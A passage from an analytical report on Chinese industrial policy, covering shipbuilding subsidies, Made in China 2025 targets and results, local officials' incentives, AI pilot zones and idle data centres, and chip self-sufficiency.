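When the model was run without the subsidies, only 64 firms entered the industry, compared with 143 with them. South Korea's average market share for 2006 to 2013 was 48% instead of 39%, and Japan's was 23% instead of 20%. If China, South Korea and Japan had made up the whole market, China's share would have been about 29% without subsidies and 41% with them. China would probably have grown anyway, but South Korea would have stayed ahead, so Zhu's aim came true largely because the government paid for it.

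Each dollar of subsidy raised the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders by only 18 cents. In simulations of each kind of subsidy alone, investment subsidies returned 74 cents on the dollar, production subsidies 50 cents and entry subsidies 32 cents. Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, inefficient firms. Only 49% of the entry money went to firms more efficient than the median, compared with 82% of the production money.

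The timing of the subsidies made the waste worse. About 90% of them came between 2006 and 2008, during a shipping boom, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. Shipping demand then collapsed in the financial crisis, and many of the new yards had too little work. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) links the policy to idle capacity, a fragmented industry and lower ship prices worldwide. In 2009 the government stopped new firms from entering, and it later steered support to an approved list of yards.

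The subsidies may have had goals other than profit. Cheaper ships lowered freight costs, and the researchers estimate that this raised China's trade by about 5%, or US$144 billion a year, while the subsidies were about US$11 billion a year. More trade isn't the same as more welfare, however. Naval construction also grew several-fold at state yards that build both warships and merchant ships. Local officials had their own reason to build yards, because their promotion often depends on output and revenue.

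### Subsidies and productivity

Made in China 2025 was meant to move Chinese industry from volume to quality, so productivity is a fairer test of it than size. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, studied manufacturers listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2011 to 2018. The government never published a list of the firms it supported, so they treated firms as beneficiaries if their annual reports mentioned the plan by name. Their main comparison is between 718 of these firms and 939 others.

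After a firm first mentioned the plan, its innovation subsidies rose by about 20% relative to other firms, but its total subsidies didn't rise. Officials may have moved money between categories or relabelled grants they would have paid anyway. When the researchers counted every firm in the ten priority industries as a beneficiary, the increase in innovation subsidies was no longer statistically significant. A firm's industry was therefore a weaker guide to its funding than its own statement that the plan applied to it.

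Spending on research and development rose by about 0.45% of sales, from an average of just under 4%. But Branstetter and Li found no significant gain in patents, productivity or profit margins, even when they extended the data to 2021. Seven years may be too short for some benefits to appear. The study also leaves out unlisted private companies.

Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, asked the same question about all cash subsidies to listed firms outside finance from 2007 to 2018. The yearly total rose from US$4 billion to US$29 billion over that period. They measured total factor productivity, the part of a firm's output that its workers, capital and materials don't account for. Larger and more profitable firms got more money, but so did less productive ones. Firms' productivity fell slightly after they received subsidies, and even grants for research or new equipment brought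 no measurable gain.

Employment did rise slightly in the year a firm received money, but it fell back the year after, which suggests that some firms hired temporarily to qualify. Interviews with managers and consultants in three eastern cities are consistent with this. Many firms pay brokers a commission to find grants and prepare applications, and may not change their business plans at all.

Japan's industrial policy offers a precedent. Beason and Weinstein (1996) found no link between government support and productivity growth across Japanese industries, though many Western observers in the 1980s had credited the country's growth to skilful policy. Officials had supported rising sectors but had also propped up weak firms with political connections.

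These results cover only one kind of support, since neither study counts cheap loans or guidance fund stakes. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. Both studies measure output by sales, adjusted for average prices in the industry, so a subsidised firm that undercuts its rivals will look less productive than it is.

### The selection problem

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because planners don't choose industries at random and may pick those that were about to grow anyway. Later growth would then be weak evidence of the plan's effect. A forecaster, though, mainly needs to know why those industries were about to grow and who already knew it.

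| Why a named industry grew | Growth before the plan | Growth after the plan | Value of the plan as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was already growing quickly | Faster than other industries | Faster | None, because the trend gives the same answer |
| Planners foresaw a take-off | Same as other industries | Faster | Useful, and evidence of foresight |
| The plan brought money | Same as other industries | Faster | Useful, but evidence only of spending |

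Growth data from before a plan can show whether an industry was already ahead. Cen and colleagues found no such lead among the American plants they studied. But growth data can't show whether planners chose industries that were about to grow or spending caused the growth, because both produce the same pattern.

Cen and colleagues use share prices to test whether American industries would have lost to Chinese rivals even without the plan. They argue that, if so, investors would have marked those industries down before the plan came out. They add that economists generally doubt that a government can predict an industry's future better than markets can. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since Chinese officials may know things about Chinese firms that American investors don't. If it is right, the Chinese industries grew because of the support they received, which also weakens any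 claim that the planners had foresight.

Selection clearly affects the Made in China 2025 results. Firms with more Chinese patents were more likely to mention the plan, and their patenting was rising faster than other firms' before they mentioned it. One government call for applications included a request for information on intellectual property. A simple comparison would have counted patents that the firms were going to file anyway as an effect of the plan.

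Conversely, if officials give money to firms in trouble, those firms may do badly afterwards even if the money helped. Comparing each firm with its own past, as Branstetter and colleagues did, accounts for permanent differences between firms but not for a decline that had already begun.

Branstetter and colleagues review two studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms, that used different methods and reached different results. Guo, Guo and Jiang (2016) matched recipients with similar firms that got no grant, and found that recipients went on to have more patents, new-product sales and exports. Wang, Li and Furman (2017) used the programme's internal records to compare applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it (a regression discontinuity), and found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. Firms close to the cut-off are nearly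 alike, so the second result is probably closer to the effect of the money itself. The gains in the matching study may reflect officials' ability to spot good applicants.

### What a named priority predicts

A priority named in a national plan gives some indication of where money will go, but little of how much. Firms that tied themselves to Made in China 2025 got more innovation subsidies but no more money overall, and government funds favoured AI only slightly more than private funds did. Forecasters should discount announced sums heavily, by about half for guidance funds. Since 2022, it has also become harder to tell from budgets which areas the government favours, because more of its support comes as mandates.

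*Output.* Plans are most strongly linked to output, but the link depends on the money arriving. Industries that were named in a five-year plan and had fast-growing subsidies gained firms and jobs faster than the rest. A plan's list is therefore a reasonable guide to which industries will expand, especially once subsidies start to rise, but a poor guide to how far or how soon. The shipbuilding targets, for example, were years too cautious.

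Being named a priority in a government plan predicted no measurable difference in productivity among listed firms, at least up to 2021. Whether the same is true for AI remains an open question. The number of software products a firm makes measures its output but not the quality of those products.

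## How local officials carry out national plans

Beijing writes China's national plans, but provincial and city officials choose which parts to act on, how soon and with which projects, and they have their own careers to consider. Researchers have traced these choices through millions of government documents.

### From a central document to a city's projects

China has five levels of government: the centre, 31 provincial units, 333 prefectures (mostly cities, and called cities here), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) studies how central policies spread down to the cities.

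Some directives set a timetable for the whole country, but most leave local governments to decide whether to take part and when. As a result, on average only about 16 of the 333 cities adopt a new central policy within three years. Those that adopt it also rewrite it heavily. The average similarity between a central document and a local version is 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no wording in common) to 1 (identical).

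China's 2017 AI plan gave local officials many tasks to choose from. In English translation, its strategic objectives take up 530 words and its list of tasks 6,704, ranging from brain-inspired chips to smart fisheries. Sheehan pointed out in a 2018 essay that a mayor can't do much to make China the world leader in AI, but can look through the tasks for something to build locally. For example, police in one Beijing district spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people in security footage. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each AI firm that moved there.

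The Communist Party's Organization Department manages appointments and promotions. Its exact criteria are secret, but economic results such as investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue are part of the assessment, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. An AI project can therefore help a mayor by bringing in investment and by showing support for something the State Council has endorsed.

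### From rewarding invention to rewarding compliance

The importance of each of these has changed over time. Luo and colleagues studied 3.7 million policy documents and government reports. Each city government reports every year on the policies it carried out the year before. The researchers collected the policy names from the reports for 2004 to 2020 and dropped vague slogans such as "promoting environmental protection", which left 115,679 distinct policies. They then searched for each name in documents going back to 1980 to find which government used it first and which ones copied it.

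Local governments started 82% of the policies, and the central government later took up about a quarter of those. These figures count each policy once, however far it spread. Central policies spread further, so the local share of a typical city's policies in a given year was lower. About 63% of the city's policies had started locally and never received central endorsement.

To measure how inventive a city was, the researchers looked at its locally started policies and gave it more credit for adopting a policy early and for adopting one that later became popular:

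invention = average of (number of cities that adopted the policy / the city's place in the order of adoption)

Suppose a city adopts two such policies, one as the first of 6 cities and the other as the fifth of 10. Its score is (6/1 + 10/5) / 2, or 4. The researchers scored compliance the same way, using policies that the central government had started. They then compared city leaders who won promotion with those who did not.

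| | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities adopting a new central policy within three years | About 10 | Nearly 30 |
| Cities adopting a new local policy within three years | About 5 | About 5 |
| Share of a city's policies that the centre started or endorsed | About 30% | 42% |
| Higher chance of promotion for a more inventive leader | 8.2% | None detectable |
| Higher chance of promotion for a more compliant leader | None detectable | 7.8% |

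In the last two rows, "more" means one standard deviation above the average. Both results remained after accounting for local economic growth, which also helps officials win promotion, though less than it used to.

Xi Jinping took power in late 2012 and prioritised making local governments obey central orders. The promotion figures are correlations, and compliant officials may have other advantages, such as a powerful patron. But the timing suggests that the change came from the top. Xi set up central "leading groups" for different fields in different years, and policymaking in each field generally became more centralised after its group was set up.

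The spread of a policy also depends on whether the people promoting it stay in office. After a city's leader left office, the policies the city had started spread about 42% more slowly. When a central minister left, the number of local governments adopting that minister's policies fell by about 23%. A forecaster should therefore consider who backs a plan and whether they are still in office.

Central government documents have become a better guide to what cities will do. Whether they are also a better guide to results depends on whether the cities that comply are suited to the industries they adopt.

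### What compliance costs

Luo and colleagues tested this on industrial policies. They measured how well an industry suited a city by looking at where investors had put their money in the ten years before the policy:

suitability = industry's share of investment in the city / industry's share of investment nationwide

If car making received 6% of a city's investment but 3% of the country's, the city's suitability for car making is 2. A second measure, based on the strength of each city's local suppliers, usually agreed with the first.

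Industries that cities promoted at the central government's prompting were 18% to 22% less suitable for those cities than industries they chose on their own. The gap was just as large among policies that offered firms cash subsidies, so officials were doing more than copying Beijing's wording to look obedient. When the central government took up a policy that had started locally, the cities that joined afterwards were much less suited to it than the earlier ones. Wind power, for example, first grew in the windy north-west, but after 2013 central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, where weak winds and poor grid connections left some wind farms idle.

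Policies had better results in more suitable cities, but the size of the effect is uncertain. By the investment measure, a policy led to 29% more industrial output, 32% more exports and 19% more patent applications in a city one standard deviation more suitable. By the supplier measure, the gains were 8%, 1% and 9%.

Local choice also suffers from rivalry between officials. City leaders with similar backgrounds compete for the same promotions, and they avoid adopting each other's policies because that would help a rival's career. The central government tends to post such leaders to economically similar cities, which have the most to learn from each other. Before 2013, each additional rival among a city's 30 closest economic peers reduced the suitability of its policies by 0.74%. The average city had almost three such rivals, which made its policies about 2% less suitable. After 2013 the effect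 disappeared, perhaps because officials no longer gained from inventing policies and so had less reason to deny credit to others.

The researchers roughly estimated that centralisation since 2013 reduced industrial output by about 580 billion yuan a year because policies suited cities less well, but raised it by about 121 billion yuan because rivalry mattered less.

This comparison leaves out goals other than local growth. The central government was more likely than local governments to promote industries on an American list of critical supply chains, which suggests that security was one of its aims. But excluding those industries did not remove the gap in suitability. The central government also did not seem to have more foresight. The industries it favoured did not have larger world markets in 2024 than those favoured by local governments, and China's exports in them had not gained more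 ground since 2000.

It is less clear how well the findings apply to AI. The policies in the study end in 2020, and past investment may be a poor guide to where a new industry will succeed, because no city has much of a record in it.

### Copying between cities

In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) examined what these policies contain and whether support reaches firms. They used large language models to read about three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and identified 768,387 of them as industrial policy. To reduce errors, they had the models quote the relevant passages, checked that the quotations appeared in the documents, and combined several models' answers to the most important questions.

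The central government issued only 13% of the documents, while provinces issued 45% and cities 39%. About 48% included targets, but only 13% mentioned performance indicators for officials. More documents included penalties (30%) than rewards (13%), so officials may be more worried about falling short than hopeful of gaining from doing well.

Fang and colleagues also measured *pass-through*, or how much lower governments copy the priorities of higher ones. For each city, industry and year, they recorded whether the city, its province and the central government backed that industry. A typical city backed only about 7% of industries in a year, so agreement by chance would be fairly rare.

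Cities followed their province's priorities more closely than Beijing's, as would be expected when cities answer to provinces and provinces answer to the centre. This pass-through from provinces to cities was weaker in richer cities and in those whose leaders had personal ties to provincial leaders, such as a shared hometown or university. It was stronger in provinces with more cities, where more officials were competing for promotion. Pass-through fell from 2005 and began to rise in 2013. The direct link between central and city priorities was mostly too weak to detect before 2013 and clear afterwards. Luo and colleagues found the same turning point with a different method, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

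When a city leader moved to another city, the new city also became about 9% more likely to back an industry that the old one had backed the year before. Neighbouring cities' choices had no such effect, so the change probably came from the leader rather than a regional trend.

According to SCCEI, firms in favoured industries received 6% more subsidies, had tax deduction rates 5.3 percentage points higher, and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to get a long-term loan. More firms also entered these industries. But favoured status was linked to higher productivity only briefly, according to Fang and colleagues' summary. Research funding, equity investment and help for industrial clusters were associated with higher productivity, while support that simply encouraged firms to enter was associated with lower productivity.

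Cities that copied an industry from early adopters attracted smaller and less productive firms than the early adopters did, and firms in the copied industry had lower revenue and profits. The copying cities were also less likely to fund research or adapt the policy to local strengths.

Copying was also associated with local protectionism, where officials favour local firms over those from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues measured trade between cities using tax invoices for 16 billion transactions from 2014 to 2018. Where cities in the same province backed similar industries, firms did more of their business within their own city. Copying may lead officials to protect local firms because it makes neighbouring cities direct competitors, but protective officials may also be more inclined to copy. The researchers present all their findings as descriptive, not causal.

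Adding up local plans is risky because they can duplicate each other. For example, if ten cities each planned to win 20% of the national market for a product, their plans would total 200% of that market. Even if every city built its factories, together they could sell at most half of what they planned.

### AI in provincial plans and pilot zones

Provincial priorities now look more alike than they have in decades, according to Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026). All 31 provincial five-year plans for 2026 to 2030 name AI as a priority, 28 name semiconductors and 27 name robotics. The mention of AI therefore doesn't help forecasters tell provinces apart, but the details are more useful. Guizhou, in the south-west, is presenting itself as a place for cheap computing, Inner Mongolia wants to specialise in computing powered by renewable energy, and Hubei is concentrating on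 memory chips.

The science ministry also tried to spread AI through selected cities. In 2019 it began approving national AI pilot zones, where local governments test uses of AI and rules for it. It planned about 20 zones by 2023 and had approved 18 by the end of 2021. The target was unusually accurate, but the ministry decided how many zones to approve, so the number of zones is no evidence of how much AI those cities developed or used.

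Some local governments are competing to subsidise AI firms. *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上* (Wang, Zhu and Lu, 2026), an article in a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, describes "computing vouchers", which pay part of a firm's bill for computing power. One southern city offers a firm up to 10 million yuan a year, while a provincial capital in the north-east offers up to 1 million. A manufacturing city near Shanghai copied its neighbours' scheme despite having little local demand for computing, and then could not give away all its vouchers. Local officials told the reporters they knew they should develop AI according to local conditions, but were afraid of falling behind.

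This is consistent with the finding that rivals avoid copying each other, because that effect was small. Economic similarity between two cities made their policies more alike by much more than rivalry between their leaders made them different. AI is also now a national priority, so a mayor who copies a neighbour's AI scheme is following Beijing and gives the neighbour little credit.

### Data centres built and left idle

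Data centres are the clearest example of local officials pursuing a national goal wastefully. In 2022, the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a project to build data centres in the west, where electricity and land are cheap, to serve customers in the crowded east. It named eight hubs, but other provinces built data centres too. Shaanxi, which was not a hub, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

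State investment in computing centres in China rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters review of procurement documents (Malay Mail, 2025). By June 2025 the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. But governments and firms cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected state bodies to buy the computing power, so they built without checking what the market needed.

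Most published figures for how much of this capacity is in use are low, but they are weaker evidence than their wide circulation suggests. Four unnamed people told Reuters that utilisation was about 20% to 30%, an unofficial estimate that most later accounts repeat. TechRadar, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that Chinese publications put idle new capacity at up to 80%. That is consistent with the Reuters estimate, though both may rest on the same industry talk.

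*Tech war* (The Star, 2024) reports the lowest figure, under 5%, from the State Information Centre, a research body under the national planning agency. This figure is a poor guide to demand for AI data centres because it measures how busy the central processors are on privately held servers, and AI work runs mainly on other chips. A company can also rent a server and leave its processor mostly idle.

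Even the 20% to 30% range is far below the government's goal of more than 60%. Distance is part of the problem. The project aimed for delays of no more than 20 milliseconds between western centres and their users by 2025, but many remote centres missed that target, which makes them unsuitable for tasks that need an instant response. Many also use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, so their capacity is hard to combine.

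Demand has since grown very quickly. Wang and colleagues report that China's AI models processed about 100 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025, and 140 trillion in March 2026. Some centres that were idle in 2025 may now be busy. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that the western city of Zhongwei has ten large data centre parks, and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all run data operations there. Xinhua is a state agency and gave no utilisation figure, but the well-known tenants are some evidence of real demand.

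Growth in national demand does not help every city, though. Wang and colleagues found one large centre where local demand was less than a third of capacity. They also spoke to the head of a state company whose data centre had to offer cheap computing to attract firms to the area. It earned enough to cover the centre's running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. According to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026), Guizhou keeps building data centres despite heavy local debt, while researchers doubt that they bring the province much economic benefit.

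As with the shipyards of the 2000s, a forecaster who relied on the plan would have correctly expected a building boom. The plan was much less useful for predicting when and where the capacity would be used.

### Beijing's warnings since 2025

China's central government has been trying to slow the rush of local AI projects. In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that new local projects were always in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, in Bloomberg Law's translation (*Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke*, 2025).

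Rules had already begun to tighten early in 2025, when the national planning agency started a review of data centres and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require new projects to have a buyer for their computing power and to reach a minimum level of use. The Strategist reports that officials have since barred new large centres in cities where existing ones run below 50% of capacity. In July 2026, Trivium China described unconfirmed reports of stricter guidance, under which local governments would need approval for larger projects and could not build centres that cost under 300 million yuan or have fewer than 1,000 server racks.

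Local governments have found ways around the limits. In some places, a private company builds the data centre and also helps to recruit firms to the area. In others, a state company buys servers and rents them out without formally building a data centre. Large projects have also continued despite the warnings. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that a small coastal town in the southern city of Dongguan announced a 100 billion yuan computing park in July 2026.

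Xi has questioned whether every province needs AI, but the national five-year plan and the AI Plus directive both promote it. If compliance decides promotions, local officials have good reason to follow the written plan, since a province that left AI out would stand out more than one that built too much. All 31 provinces named AI as a priority less than a year after Xi's rebuke. A lack of money may restrain them more than Xi's criticism, and Sheehan lists local governments' money shortages among the main reasons to doubt that AI Plus will work.

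### Numbers reported upward

Assessment also affects the data used to check a plan. Local governments collect many of the figures their superiors judge them by, so officials who miss a target can misreport the figure instead of trying harder to meet it.

In January 2018, Inner Mongolia's government admitted that it had overstated the region's 2016 industrial output by 290 billion yuan, about 40% of the reported total. A correction that large could change the result of a test. If a province with a target of 100 billion yuan reported exactly that amount and then made the same 40% correction, its ratio of outcome to target would fall from 1 to 0.6.

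Nobody has published a similar correction for a local AI industry, but AI figures are easier to inflate than factory output, which has a fairly clear definition. A local government can report a larger AI industry by counting more software companies as AI firms. It can also truthfully report the full capacity of a data centre that hardly anyone uses.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using records that firms or agencies keep for other purposes. For example, Fang and colleagues used tax invoices, which firms have a reason not to inflate because they must pay tax on any sales they invent. Electricity use would similarly show whether a data centre is operating.

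### When coordination works: trains and cars

Duplication isn't inevitable in China. Chen and Tang's *When China's Industrial Policy Works* compares high-speed rail, where the central government kept control, with conventional cars, where it did not. Both industries were national priorities in which the government hoped to learn from foreign companies through joint ventures.

In 2005 China's railway ministry merged 41 local railway bureaus into 18 and took away their right to buy trains, so foreign manufacturers could sell only to the ministry. The ministry required them to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, and refused to pay if the Chinese partners failed to master the technology. In the negotiations with Siemens, the price of a train fell from 350 million yuan to 250 million, and the technology fee fell from 390 million euros to 80 million.

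The ministry also limited the market to three Chinese manufacturers, which competed on technical goals but could count on a profit margin of about 15%. It used rivalry between local governments too, building lines first for the provinces and cities that paid first. Local governments put more than 1.4 trillion yuan into 158 projects. By 2015 China had its own train that could run at 350 kilometres an hour, and by 2022 it had about 61% of the world's high-speed track.

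China's car industry had no strong central ministry. Responsibility passed between an industry association, a state company and a series of departments too junior to give orders to provinces. The State Council's 1994 plan set a target for the three largest carmakers to have 70% of the market by 2000. But local governments wanted their own car factories, and China had about 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. In 2001, 60% of them made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year. The carmakers competed with one another for foreign partners, which weakened their bargaining position, and foreign companies still produced about 80% of China's engines by value from 2004 to 2013.

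Chen and Tang conclude that industrial policy needs a strong lead agency, but two cases can't establish that, particularly when they chose them because one succeeded and the other failed. The industries also differ, since a railway ministry can be the only buyer of trains but no ministry can buy cars for millions of households. Strong central control has drawbacks too. Liu Zhijun, the minister who ran the railway programme, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2013.

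Local defiance also had some benefits. The city of Wuhu secretly founded the carmaker Chery against central policy, and by 2015 Chery was among the few Chinese firms exporting cars, though mostly cheap ones. A central agency strong enough to enforce the 1994 plan would probably have stopped Wuhu. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that local governments often choose industries better than the centre does.

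In most respects, AI is more like the car industry than high-speed rail. It has many buyers and private producers, and the science ministry that led the 2017 plan had authority over few companies. Sheehan warned in 2018 against using the high-speed rail network as a model for how China would develop AI. Forecasters should therefore expect many entrants and much duplication, and the total may reach the national target even if many local projects fail.

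Data centres are the part of AI most like the railways, because the state can decide where to build them and connect them in a network. The industry ministry and the three state telecoms companies are trying to link the country's public computing centres by 2028, so that customers can buy spare capacity from a single national cloud service. But they have to connect thousands of centres that local governments and companies have already built, whereas the railway ministry took control of buying before most of the trains existed.

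## Made in China 2025: targets and results

Made in China 2025 is a good test of whether China's plans work as forecasts, because it set many numerical targets and most of the deadlines have passed. The 2015 plan is the first stage of a programme that runs to 2049, by which time the government wants China to lead the world in manufacturing. The plan's roadmap, the Green Book, has more than 250 targets, mostly for 2020 and 2025.

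The plan covers ten sectors: information technology (including chips), machine tools and robots, aerospace, ships and offshore equipment, rail equipment, energy-saving and new energy vehicles, electrical equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices.

AI is not one of the ten priority sectors of Made in China 2025, although some news reports list it, such as Ding Yi's *China 'Unlikely' to Reach Goal of 70% Self-Sufficiency in Chip Production* (2020) in Caixin. The government covered AI in a separate plan in 2017. The Made in China 2025 goals closest to AI are those for chips, software and robots, so the plan's results are better evidence of how well Chinese planners forecast manufacturing than of how well they forecast AI.

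Chinese officials stopped using the plan's name in 2018, after criticism from the United States and Europe. But Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) found in their Rhodium Group study, *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, that the policies continued under other names, so comparing the targets with the results still makes sense.

### Hits, misses and a partial case

The results in this table come from Blaugher and colleagues (November 2025). Most are from 2023 or 2024 because full 2025 figures did not yet exist.

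| Green Book figure | Around 2015 | Latest result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms sell 3 million new energy vehicles a year by 2025 | Under 100,000 electric vehicles made | 3.5 million in 2021 | Hit |
| Chinese firms supply over 80% of China's new energy generating equipment by 2025 | Solar 47%, wind over 95% | Solar over 80% | Hit |
| Chinese brands have 70% of China's robot market by 2025 | 18% | 52% in the first nine months of 2024 | Partial |
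| Chinese airliners have 10% of the home market by 2025 | None in service | 7% in 2024 | Miss |
| Chinese firms have 80% of the home market for computer-controlled machine tools by 2025 | No comparable figure | About 33% | Miss |
| Domestic output meets 49% of chip demand by 2020 (a projection) | 41%, on the drafters' count | 16.6% in 2020, on a different count | Miss |

China met its target for new energy vehicles, which are mainly electric cars and plug-in hybrids, four years early. By 2024, Chinese brands were selling about 10 million a year at home, more than three times the target. The Wire China's *Grading Day* (2025), the source of the starting figure in the table, reports that few foreign observers believed China would meet the plan's goals. The target was therefore ambitious and right about the direction of change, but far too low as a forecast. The planners seem not to have expected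 electric cars to overtake petrol cars, since many of their figures concerned the fuel consumption of combustion engines.

China would have met some targets if earlier trends had continued. Chinese firms already had over 95% of the home market for wind turbines in 2015, well above the 80% target. In shipbuilding, China's share of world deliveries rose from 5% in 1999 to 36% in 2015. Extending that growth linearly gives 53% for 2024, the same share that Blaugher and colleagues report. The Green Book's ship targets were for more specialised vessels, and China did less well on those. It aimed for half of the world market for high-tech ships by 2025, but in 2024 it won 38% of new orders for tankers that carry liquefied natural gas.

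A missed target can still be a useful forecast, as the one for robots was. The target was a Chinese share of 70% and the actual share was 52%, so the target was wrong by 18 percentage points. A forecast of no change from 18% would have been wrong by 34. The target's skill relative to no change is therefore 1 − 18/34, or 0.47. Boullenois and colleagues give a share of 29% for 2015, which reduces the skill to 0.22. No change is also an easy baseline to beat, since the Chinese share was already rising.

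The drafters forecast the size of the robot market fairly accurately. They expected sales to grow by about 15% a year, and sales tripled between 2015 and 2024, or about 13% a year. They were mainly wrong about the Chinese share.

A separate target was for one or two Chinese companies to be among the world's top five robot makers. China met it when the appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, a leading German robot company. The robot makers that China had built up itself each had less than 2% of the world market by value.

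The state-owned company COMAC was supposed to deliver its first C919, a competitor to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, by 2020. It did so in 2023. The 7% share in the table is based on the 13 C919s delivered in 2024. The Wire China counts 14 C919s in total, against almost 1,400 Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s delivered to Chinese airlines over about a decade, a share of about 1%. China also missed the five other aviation targets that Blaugher and colleagues checked, including those for helicopters and jet engines.

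On the 2024 figures, airliners reached 70% of their target and robots 74%. Despite these similar results, it makes sense to call robots a partial success and airliners a miss, because Chinese robot makers compete for private customers, while only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders for the C919.

China also did very well in drones, although the Green Book's goals for them were vague and included no numerical target. The Chinese company DJI has almost 70% of the world market. It was already the leading drone maker in 2015, which may be why the planners saw no need for a number.

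Across manufacturing as a whole, China's world share grew much more slowly after the plan's launch in 2015 than before. According to Boullenois and colleagues, it rose from 14% in 2008 to 26% in 2015. By 2023 it was 28.8%. New Zealand's foreign ministry (2026), in *Made in China 2025 - From assembly line to advanced manufacturing*, nevertheless associates the launch with a marked acceleration in growth. The slowdown isn't strong evidence against the plan, since a country that already makes a quarter of the world's goods has less room to increase its share, and the plan aimed for better manufacturing, not simply more.

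The Chinese Academy of Engineering tries to measure manufacturing quality with an index that includes innovation, brands and efficiency. China ranked fourth in 2012 with 89 points, behind the United States, Japan and Germany, and was still fourth in 2022 with 124. Its gap with Germany fell from 30 points to 9, but its gap with the United States fell only from 67 to 58.

### Chips

Chips are the plan's best-known failure. The first Green Book set targets for domestic chip output of 49% of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030. Blaugher and colleagues put the 2020 result at 16.6%, about a third of the target.

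The 49% figure was a projection that later readers took for a target, as discussed in the section on planners. In CSET's translation, the roadmap sets other objectives for 2020, such as average sales growth of more than 20% a year and mass production with 16- and 14-nanometre technology. (A smaller number generally means a more advanced chip.) Boullenois and colleagues also conclude that the plan has no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips.

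Some readers also credited the plan with chip targets that it doesn't contain. Chai's *China IC self-sufficiency rate to reach 40% by 2020*, an article by the Taiwanese research firm Digitimes, describes self-sufficiency targets of 40% for 2020 and 70% for 2025. Many later articles repeat them. The 70% figure matches the plan's general goal for core components and key materials, which may be its source.

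#### What counts as a Chinese chip

The gap between 49% and 16.6% is partly a difference in counting, because the drafters believed that China already met 41% of its own chip demand in 2015, and its chip industry did not shrink by more than half in the next five years.

Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*, concluded that in the 2017 edition the drafters must have counted all chips made in China as Chinese, including those from factories owned by Samsung, Intel and other foreign companies, and assumed that none were exported. Foreign companies made most of the chips produced in China and exported many of them. The drafters estimated Chinese output at US$65 billion for 2016, while the market research firm IC Insights estimated it at only US$24 billion for 2018.

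China's chip self-sufficiency rate also depends on whether it includes chips made in China by companies based elsewhere. Ye's *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target* reports that factories in China made 15.7% of the chips sold there in 2019, but companies based in China made only 6.1%.

Growth in self-sufficiency is easier to compare than its level. EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* gives IC Insights figures in which the share of chips made in China rises from 10.2% in 2010 to 15.9% in 2020. If the share rose steadily, it was about 13% in 2015 and grew by roughly a fifth over the next five years. The first edition projected a rise from 41% to 49%, also about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the 2015 figure is an estimate, but it suggests that the first edition was much further off on the level of self-sufficiency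 than on its growth.

The 2017 edition is harder to defend. It raised the projected share for 2020 to 58%. The share was 33% in 2016, so it would have had to grow by three-quarters in four years. The edition also raised the estimate of China's chip market in 2015 from US$118 billion to US$166 billion. With the first edition's output figure, the larger market would cut the 2015 share from 41% to 29%, so the 2017 edition projected faster progress from a lower starting point.

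Outside forecasters disagreed about chips at the time. Digitimes thought China could reach or exceed 40% by 2020. Evertiq's *Without technology, China's 'MIC 2025' to fall short of its goals* reports that IC Insights called the supposed targets unrealistic, which proved correct.

#### Older chips, money and export controls

Blaugher and colleagues expected Chinese manufacturers to supply about 30% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. If that share is measured the same way as the 16.6% for 2020, it would have nearly doubled in five years.

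Much of the growth was in older chips (28 nanometres or larger), which are used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. Chinese firms' share of world capacity for older logic chips, the kind that process data, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. China's capacity for older chips grew more than four times faster than world demand. China depended entirely on foreign firms for memory chips in 2015, but by 2022 Chinese firms supplied about 10% to 15% of demand, according to Boullenois and colleagues.

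The Chinese state invested more than US$150 billion in chips between 2014 and 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production under its CHIPS Act of 2022. A further US$47.5 billion fund announced in May 2024 could bring the total to nearly US$200 billion.

China found it easier to build factories with the money than to develop technology. Chinese firms supplied only 16% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in late 2024, compared with the Green Book's figure of 50% for 2020. For equipment that makes 20- to 14-nanometre chips, the share was 9.6% in 2023. China's imports of chipmaking machines more than tripled between 2015 and 2023, so the new factories made the country more reliant on foreign tools.

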